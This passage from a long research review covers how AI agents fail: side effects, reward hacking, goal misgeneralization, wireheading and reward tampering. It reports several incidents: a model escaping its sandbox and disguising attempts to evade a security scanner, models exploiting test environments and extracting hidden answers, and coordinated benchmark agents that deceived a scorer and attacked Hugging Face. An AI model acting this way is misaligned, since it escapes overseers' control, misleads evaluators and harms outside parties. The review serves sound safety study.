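3. Satisfy the constraint in another way, for example by copying the file to tape.
4. Otherwise, leave the action out and look for another.

If no plan passes this test, the agent refuses the request.

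A "restore" constraint only has to hold when the agent finishes, and the goal takes priority over it. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, but if the user's request requires leaving one decompressed, the agent carries out the request.

Strict preferences can contradict one another, as the haulage company's rules about punctuality and speed did, but dont-disturb constraints can't, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. They also take little computation to check, and a single constraint can cover every file on the disk, including files the designer doesn't know about.

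These constraints only help if somebody thinks of them. A user who forgot the fire exit when stating preferences will probably forget it again when listing constraints. The fixed order of priority also rules out compromise. If the tape drive is broken, the agent will let the disk fill up and the whole system stop rather than delete one unimportant file. Weld and Etzioni recognize that their constraints handle trade-offs poorly, and they leave open how much an agent may use up. Some goals can't be achieved without using something up, but finding the plan that uses the least may mean examining every plan. Their method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation and that nothing but the agent changes the world.

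Planners have since become better at enforcing such rules. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, describe a planner that learns during its search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early. This makes constraints more practical to use, but it doesn't help people identify constraints they haven't thought of.

### Protecting what others can do

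An agent could instead try to change as little as possible, which requires no list. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues test this by treating every fact that the goal doesn't mention as a soft goal to leave unchanged. They then use Keyder and Geffner's rewriting method, which lets an ordinary planner find the plan with the fewest side effects.

A count of changes gives a broken vase and a moved chair the same weight. The researchers therefore also count how many other agents' goals the plan makes impossible, and how many of their existing plans it ruins. In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't enter an oily square, and the truck can clean at most three. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain.

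| What the planner minimizes | Facts changed | Animals' plans ruined | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Ruined plans | not reported | 1 | not reported | 6.5 s |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimizing the number of changes left the animals no better off. In another problem, about painting floor tiles, it reduced the number of changed facts from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. When the planner minimized blocked goals directly, it blocked none in any of the other eleven problems.

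These results are good evidence that an agent should count effects on people instead of effects on objects. But the planner knew in advance which goals the others might have. If nobody tells it that people may need to leave the building in a fire, it will still block the exit. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals could even make the unlisted ones harder to achieve. Their method also considers only the next goal someone pursues after the agent has finished, so it does not cover people acting at the same time as the agent.

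### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent can allow for things that nobody listed if it stops treating the stated objective as complete. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this called inverse reward design. They assume that a designer writes a reward function with certain environments in mind and picks one that produces good behaviour there. The agent therefore treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, using Bayes' rule:

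P(intended reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | intended reward) × P(intended reward).

The first term on the right is high if an agent that follows the stated reward would also score well on the intended reward in the environments the designer had in mind. The method doesn't assume that it would do so in other environments.

Suppose a designer develops a robot in a building with concrete and carpeted floors, then sends it to one where some of the floor is covered in wet paint. The stated reward does not penalize crossing paint. But the designer would have written the same reward whether crossing paint was harmless or disastrous, because the first building had none. The robot therefore remains uncertain about paint, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the paint.

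The same reasoning applies to the agent in the example with a and b. The designer tested it only while it had spare units, when b never changed. "Increase a" would have been a good instruction in those tests whatever b was worth, so the agent has no reason to treat b as worthless. It should stop at (6, 4) or ask before giving up any b.

This remedy addresses unstated preferences more directly than a list of constraints does, because it changes what the agent concludes from the user's silence. But a cautious agent will also avoid harmless novelties, such as floor tiles in an unfamiliar colour. It must also be able to distinguish wet paint from concrete. And if the robot blocked a fire exit in the original building and the designer didn't notice, the agent will take the designer's silence as approval.

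### Learning agents since 2017

Much of the later work gives learning agents a penalty for affecting their surroundings. The penalty needs a baseline, and many methods use what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, warns that an agent penalized this way may avoid pursuing its objective at all, or may achieve it and then undo the result. For example, a robot could bring its owner coffee and then take it away, so that the office ends up as it would have been had the robot done nothing.

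In 2019 and 2020, researchers tried rewarding agents for keeping their own options open. For example, the agent in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) is rewarded for staying able to complete other tasks it might receive later. This discourages it from breaking a vase it may one day have to move. Klassen and colleagues point out that preserving an agent's own options doesn't necessarily preserve other people's. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter person can't.

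In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) reward the agent according to how well others can expect to do after it has finished. Adjusting the weight of this reward produced behaviour that ranged from selfish to selfless in small grid environments.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the method to side effects on what people know and believe. In an example, a robot cooks a meal in a kitchen and leaves before a person comes in. The person hasn't seen what the robot did and can't see inside closed cupboards. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of the robot's behaviour.

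| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person can see everything | Robot that allows for what the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes and will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person wants the utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants the dishes and will check only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
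| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The ordinary robot puts everything in the nearest cupboard, so the person looks for the dishes in the wrong place. It also knocks over the warning sign, and the person slips. In the last row, the harm comes from a true belief. The robot leaves the cupboard open, and the person sees the food, eats it and falls ill.

The designer still has to decide how much the person's interests count. Returning everything to its place lowers the robot's reward by 4. The ordinary robot's shortcut lowers the person's reward by 7 if they want the dishes and by nothing if they want the utensils, or by 3.5 on average if both are equally likely. A robot that gave the person's reward the same weight as its own would prefer the shortcut to returning everything. The researchers gave the person's reward about four times the weight of the robot's. They also wrote the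 person's possible habits into the program by hand, and regard learning these from observation as an important unsolved problem.

The open questions listed in a 2020 survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, include settings with several agents and settings that an agent can only partly observe. The kitchen experiments make some progress on both, but the robot itself could still see everything, and only one person used the kitchen after it.

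### Agents outside their authorized scope

AI agents today often work under restrictions that their tasks don't mention, such as a sandbox (a closed environment meant to limit what the agent can affect). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how an internal model went beyond such limits. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods and was letting a limited number of staff use it under monitoring.

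In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner stopped it, it disguised what it was doing, but it told the user that it was trying to get past the scanner.

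These cases only partly involve an unstated preference. The user had said where to post the results, and the model had to choose between two conflicting instructions. The sandbox case is closer to the fire exit case, because nobody had written "stay inside the sandbox" into the task. The model treated the barrier as an obstacle to its goal. An agent that used the reasoning in inverse reward design would have taken the barrier as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

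Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met similar restrictions. They appeared safe under the same rules because they stopped sooner, much as the agent in the example appears safe until it has used its spare units.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Checking each action separately isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve.

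When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was an ordinary side effect. After several of its searches stalled, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it did anything. OpenAI then restored limited access and says it has seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks since. Outsiders can't work out how much the safeguards reduced the risk, because OpenAI doesn't say how often the incidents occurred before or after the changes, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replays.

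## Failures from goals met as written but not as meant

The agents in the previous section did harm because someone had left something out of the goal. An agent can also fail at the very thing the user asked for. Suppose the office robot's owner wants a warm office, and the designer tries to express this through the thermostat. The attempt can go wrong in three ways:

- The measure comes apart from its target. The designer rewards the robot each time it turns the thermostat up, so it turns the dial down and up all morning.
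- The robot learns a different goal. In every training office the thermostat was next to the window, and the robot learned to go to the window. In the owner's office the thermostat is by the door.
- The goal's terms stop fitting the world. The goal is "thermostat high", and the heating breaks down. The robot achieves its goal, but the office is cold.

### When a better score means a worse result

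A learning agent's reward function is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. In 2016, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for collecting items along the course, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. People also pursue proxies. Some American universities, for example, have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

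Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when this can happen. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward an agent can expect if it follows the policy π. A proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score can never lower the true reward.

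In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | A higher score never means fewer clean rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
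| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | Two rooms are always worth more than one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

A designer can therefore simplify a reward safely in some cases, but safe and unsafe simplifications look much alike. The designer needs to know the true values to tell them apart.

Even the safe proxies in the table become hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy in the first row ignores the kitchen, so cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 but a true value of 1. If the robot instead tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, the expected proxy score and expected true value are both 0.5. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy despite its lower true value.

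Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can choose any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Expected reward changes in proportion to how often the agent does each thing, so if the two rewards put even slightly different relative values on two things, some exchange between them will raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite list of policies, some informative unhackable proxy always exists, but again the designer would have to know the true reward to find it.

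Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also may not lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rose alongside the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

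*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding definition that compares the agent with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward when the reference policy is in use. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

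J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy).

This definition excludes harmless disagreements and depends on whether the designer would have been better off without the optimization. It is also a standard that designers can sometimes meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its repair method produces rewards that are not hackable in this sense.

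### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these cases is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, Keith Hoskin reworded it in the 1990s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

This example shows why a measure can work well at first and then fail. Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible plans, with 1,000 at each whole-number value to the user from 0 to 9. A plan's score equals its value, except that ten plans trigger a fault that records a score of 100. The agent picks at random from the highest-scoring plans it has found, and a more powerful search leaves fewer plans to pick from.

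| Agent picks from | Average value if the faulty plans are spread evenly over the values | Average value if the faulty plans are all worthless |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 plans | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Top 1,000 | 8.96 | 8.91 |
| Top 100 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| Top 10 | 4.50 | 0.00 |

The fault affects only one plan in a thousand, so the score and the value agree almost perfectly across the whole set. A moderate search nearly doubles the average value, but a search powerful enough to isolate the ten faulty plans does no better than a random choice in the middle column and much worse than one in the last.

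El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect mathematically by examining how the measure and the goal correlate among the highest-scoring options. The result depends on the tail of the gap between the two, meaning how often that gap is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and adds a benign case in which optimization remains useful. Broadly, optimization is benign when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps. In the example above, no plan is worth more than 9 but the gap can reach 100, so the gap determines which plans score highest.

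### Locating the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from these results that nobody can know beforehand how much optimization is too much. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never produces a system that perfectly maximizes its objective. The model can't represent every possible behaviour, it learns from limited data, and training stops before reaching the best result.
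2. The objective is itself only an approximation of what the developer wants.
3. There is therefore always a gap between the measure and the goal, and the tail of this gap determines whether further optimization helps or harms.
4. To calculate the tail, the developer would need an exact mathematical description of the goal, which is what the developer lacks in the first place.
5. The developer therefore can't calculate the breaking point, and should limit optimization as a matter of principle.

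The fourth step is the strongest part of the argument, because anyone who could write down the exact goal would use it as the objective. The claim that harm is the "plausible default" for general-purpose systems has less support. As Maier and colleagues note, mathematicians have proved the results about tails only for particular families of distributions. They expect large gaps because an objective for such a system leaves many things unconstrained, which is a sensible reason but not a measurement of the gaps.

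A developer who can't calculate the breaking point may still notice it, because people often recognize a bad result that they couldn't have defined. In the example with 10,000 plans, checking 100 plans at random would miss all ten faulty ones about 90% of the time, but checking the ten highest-scoring plans would reveal the fault at once. A developer can therefore increase optimization in stages and have people examine the best-scoring behaviour at each stage. This works only if people can judge that behaviour, which is harder when the work is long and technical or when the agent hides what it did.

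Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or using a model with less capacity. The argument is a good reason for caution, but as in the earlier example with a and b, the developer can't choose the right limit without knowing what the objective leaves out.

### Language-model agents that target the scorer

In a controlled test of this behaviour in 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues instructed reasoning models to win against a chess engine, as Maier and colleagues report. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the test environment to register a win once they had inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play. An evaluator who tested the models only against weak opponents might therefore have missed these exploits.

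Cheating can also make it impossible to measure a model's ability. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, expresses this ability as a "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

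METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

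| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three treatments shows what the model can do without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task within the rules, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI.

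METR believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. It finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

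A much larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

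A mistake in the set-up made many of the agents' tasks impossible. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of text called a flag, which it was supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular weakness. The agents soon found another way to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness, so they set out to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing correct answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no honest solution.

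The incident shows how far the effects of a gap between measure and target can spread. When a task is impossible, any plan that passes is a hack, so searching harder for a passing plan can only lead to cheating. An agent following Boutilier's loop would have recorded the failure and derived another goal, such as telling the user that the task was impossible.

But the desire for a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. Agents that joined the attack also recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues attribute their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report,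 but the investigators state that, apart from redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Goals mislearned in training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward when that goal leads to nearly the same behaviour during training as the intended one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this problem in several settings in 2022, as did Rohin Shah and colleagues, and both groups called it goal misgeneralization.

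*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The mouse's reward depends only on the cheese, but in training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is almost as good a rule as "go to the cheese". If the designer later puts the cheese somewhere else, a mouse that learned the first rule will run skilfully through the maze to an empty corner.

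They prove that ordinary training allows this if mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of mazes after training, and the mouse loses 0.8 in each, its average reward is 0.72 below the best possible. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on which rule is easier for the agent to learn.

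Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimize its worst regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. A second program looks for the mazes where regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. For the corner-seeking mouse, these are the mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner. Its regret there is 0.8, far outside the tolerance of 0.02, so training can't stop with that policy. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst regret is within a given tolerance of the lowest achievable, its reward on any mixture of mazes is within the same tolerance of the best possible.

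In experiments in small grid worlds, ordinary training on random mazes produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better but sometimes failed, because they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. The guarantee also assumes that the designer can create situations that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those situations. If every available maze has its cheese in the corner, the second program can't find one that separates the goals. The agent would then need some other safeguard, such as asking an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

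*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates which goals agents learn when they train on one goal after another. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve trained on one object, and 96 on one object and then another. The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, running each of 276 pairs 100 times.

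The training didn't specify how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using the same formula that reward learning applies to people's comparisons. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Each agent had in effect acquired a rough preference ordering over the objects.

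The orderings depended on all of an agent's training. Shape usually affected them more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about any new features. For example, an agent that trains on black crosses and then red crosses tends to value crosses strongly and redness only weakly. Reversing the two stages could considerably change an agent's final preferences.

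A designer therefore can't identify an agent's goal from its latest training alone. Brown and Young also predict an agent's choices from its training history by simulating how a few values, such as the weight on a shape, change during training. Their method predicts well even for types of training history not used to fit it. But the agents are small networks in simple mazes, and a language model's training involves far more possible goals than twelve coloured shapes.

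### When the goal's terms stop fitting the world

"Thermostat high" was a reasonable goal while the heating worked. Boutilier's theory tends to produce goals of this kind because it requires a complete-knowledge goal to be controllable. The robot can always set the dial, but it can warm the office only if the heating works, so "the office is warm" is merely influenceable. The derived goal is therefore about the dial. If the preference ordering mentions only the dial, as in his example, the robot has no record of why the owner wanted it high.

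The designer can fix this case by adding "the office is warm" and "the heating works" to the list of propositions and ranking the worlds by warmth. When the heating fails, the best worlds might then be those in which the robot brings an electric heater. Wellman and Doyle suggested the same remedy for the raincoat, where the more basic goal was to be dry. But the designer has to know which other propositions will matter, and an agent that learns may come to describe the world in terms the designer never considered.

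de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the general problem. An ontology is the set of states and objects that an agent's model of the world contains. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no such atoms as basic objects, it can't evaluate its goal until it finds a translation.

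de Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one. If φ is the translation and U is the original utility function, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When φ divides a new state among several old states, the agent takes the average of their utilities. The agent finds φ, together with a translation in the other direction, as follows:

1. Take a state in one model, translate it into the other, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back.
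2. Compare the result with the first model's own prediction, and do the same for what the agent expects to see.
3. Adjust both translations until the total difference is as small as possible.

His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four places and then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc's program found this translation:

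| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still aims for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But the program found several translations, depending on where its search began, and this one was the best of ten attempts. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same.

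The translation also depends on what the robot can observe, which may not include what the owner cares about. Suppose the robot's old model has two states, "thermostat low" and "thermostat high", and its new model also includes whether the heating works. If the robot can see only the dial, "high with broken heating" looks and behaves exactly like the old "high". The method therefore translates it as "high" and gives it full utility, although the office is cold and the owner wants to be warm. If the robot could feel only the temperature, the same state would look more like the old "low".

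*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) examines the difficulty when the old model belongs to a person and the new one to an AI system. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, a person wants strangers to be happy, not just to look happy in photographs. An AI system that learned to satisfy only the person's estimates of these variables would have the wrong goal. In Wentworth's example, a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if a genocide appears in the news, but doesn't notice one that goes unreported. The system may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

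Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. People can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and some actions may involve concepts they lack, just as someone in the Middle Ages had no concept of genetic engineering. People's own choices also provide too little evidence of their preferences. Someone may care about strangers but never make a choice that affects them, so their choices wouldn't reveal this concern.

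If the system plans with the person's model of the world, it will repeat the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own more accurate model, that model may not include the things the person cares about. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world can satisfy the wish.

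One possible answer is to find patterns that any good model would contain. Trees resemble one another in many ways, so even a system with a very different view of the world would benefit from a concept of trees, and could match it to the human one. This may work for many everyday concepts, but it can't work for ghosts, which don't exist. In such cases the agent should report that it found no match, because adopting the nearest concept could lead it to pursue something the person never wanted.

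A language model can explain what people mean by "a warm office", but as with the fire exit, this helps only if the model uses that meaning when it derives its goals. An agent and a user can also mean different things by the same word. For the agent, a "clean" floor might be one without visible dirt, while the user also means that a baby can safely crawl on it.

The agent could also leave the translation to the people whose values are at stake. People often revise their concepts when they learn something new, and an agent could learn how they would want to revise them. In the office, the robot could tell the owner that the thermostat is high but the room is cold, and ask what to do. This works when the owner can understand the change, but it is much harder when the agent's new model contains concepts that no person has.

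### Telling the causes apart

A designer can begin by checking how well the agent's behavior scores on the goal as written. The mouse in the empty corner earns no reward for cheese, so its written goal was sound, and it either learned a different goal or lacked the skill to reach the cheese. The robot that keeps turning the dial and the robot in the cold office both score well. To tell these two cases apart, the designer has to change either the amount of optimization or the state of the world.

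| Cause | Score on the written goal | When the failure appears | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure comes apart from target | high | The agent searches harder, or has no honest way to succeed | Weaken the search, or make the task solvable, and see whether the failure disappears |
| Mislearned goal | low, although the agent acts skilfully | A new situation separates two goals that agreed in training | Offer both goals at once and record which one the agent pursues |
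| Terms no longer fit | high | The world or the agent's model of it changes | Restore the earlier conditions, for example by repairing the heating, and repeat the same behaviour |

Testing for a mislearned goal takes many trials in varied situations, because a mouse that misses the cheese once may just be lost. If it reaches the corner from every starting point, it is pursuing the corner. The test also has to distinguish between the goals the mouse could plausibly have learned. If the designer suspects the corner but the mouse has learned to follow the left-hand wall, moving the cheese won't reveal that.

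Two causes can also combine, as may have happened in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that trains on automatically scored tasks can learn "pass the scorer" instead of "solve the task", because the two agree whenever the scorer is accurate. When it later meets an impossible task, it has a reason to cheat. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether they can trace such misbehaviour to training runs that reinforced it. If some training runs rewarded cheating, OpenAI would need to correct the scorers it used in them. If the scorers rewarded only honest solutions, it would need to add tasks where solving the problem and passing the scorer require different actions.

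## Failures from changing the evidence or the preferences

An agent derives its goals from evidence about the world and from the user's preferences, and it treats both as given. But a robot can often move its own sensors, and a recommendation service can change what its users like. Changing the evidence or the preferences may then be easier than doing what the user wanted.

### Goals about the world and goals about observations

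Suppose the office robot reads the temperature from a sensor on the wall. Its goal could be "the office is at 21°C" or "the sensor reads 21°C". Turning on the heating achieves both goals in an hour. Holding a lamp against the sensor takes a minute but achieves only the second.

A robot with the first goal also depends on the sensor, because it has no other way to find out the temperature. The two robots differ in how they judge a plan. Both predict that the lamp would leave the office cold and the reading wrong, but the first rejects the lamp for that reason and the second picks it. The second robot already predicts the temperature correctly, so better information would not change its choice.

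*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes this failure, wireheading, from other reward hacking. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. In most reward hacking, the measure works as designed but captures the designer's intention badly, whereas a wireheading agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better measure can fix the first problem, but wireheading calls for a design in which the agent can't control the measurement or has no reason to.

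Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that designers define an agent's goal over its model of the environment instead of over its observations. On his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This argument works for things the agent has to model correctly for its own purposes, but it is weaker for things that matter only to the user, because even an accurate model may omit them, as Wentworth pointed out.

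### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) study the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can program the box to pass on what the world sends or replace it with anything the agent likes. The paper considers four ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
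|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by a series of observations | Shows itself the shortest series that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because its own output teaches it nothing about the world outside |

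The reward-seeking agent can alter the reward without altering its other observations, so it can still reason about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to alter the observations they need for that reasoning.

An agent may use the box before it is sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward per step, between 0 and 1, that the agent earns without it. Trying the box is worth at least P × 1. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume that the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

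P > 1 / (2 − r).

If the agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work, the threshold is 67%, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

The result for the goal-seeking agent depends on Ring and Orseau defining goals only in terms of observations, so it doesn't apply to an agent that wants the office itself to be warm. The knowledge-seeking agent is not much help to a designer, because it only wants to learn and has no reason to turn on the heating. Ring and Orseau also argue that, if the world can alter the agent's program, a reward-seeking agent with a box can behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

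### Tracing the incentive in a causal diagram

An agent can also tamper with the rule that computes its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, show how to look for such incentives with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent whose reward function is open to change has two routes from its action to its reward:

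- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The agent can have an incentive to change something only if that thing lies on a route from its action to its reward, so the designer can rule out the incentive when there is no such route. Being on a route makes the incentive possible but not certain.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user values each diamond there at +1 and each rock at −1, but the robot's reward function starts with the values swapped. The user corrects the reward function if the robot passes by. The robot can also flip either value itself by standing on a particular square. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three.

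| How the robot judges a plan | What it does | Its own final score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
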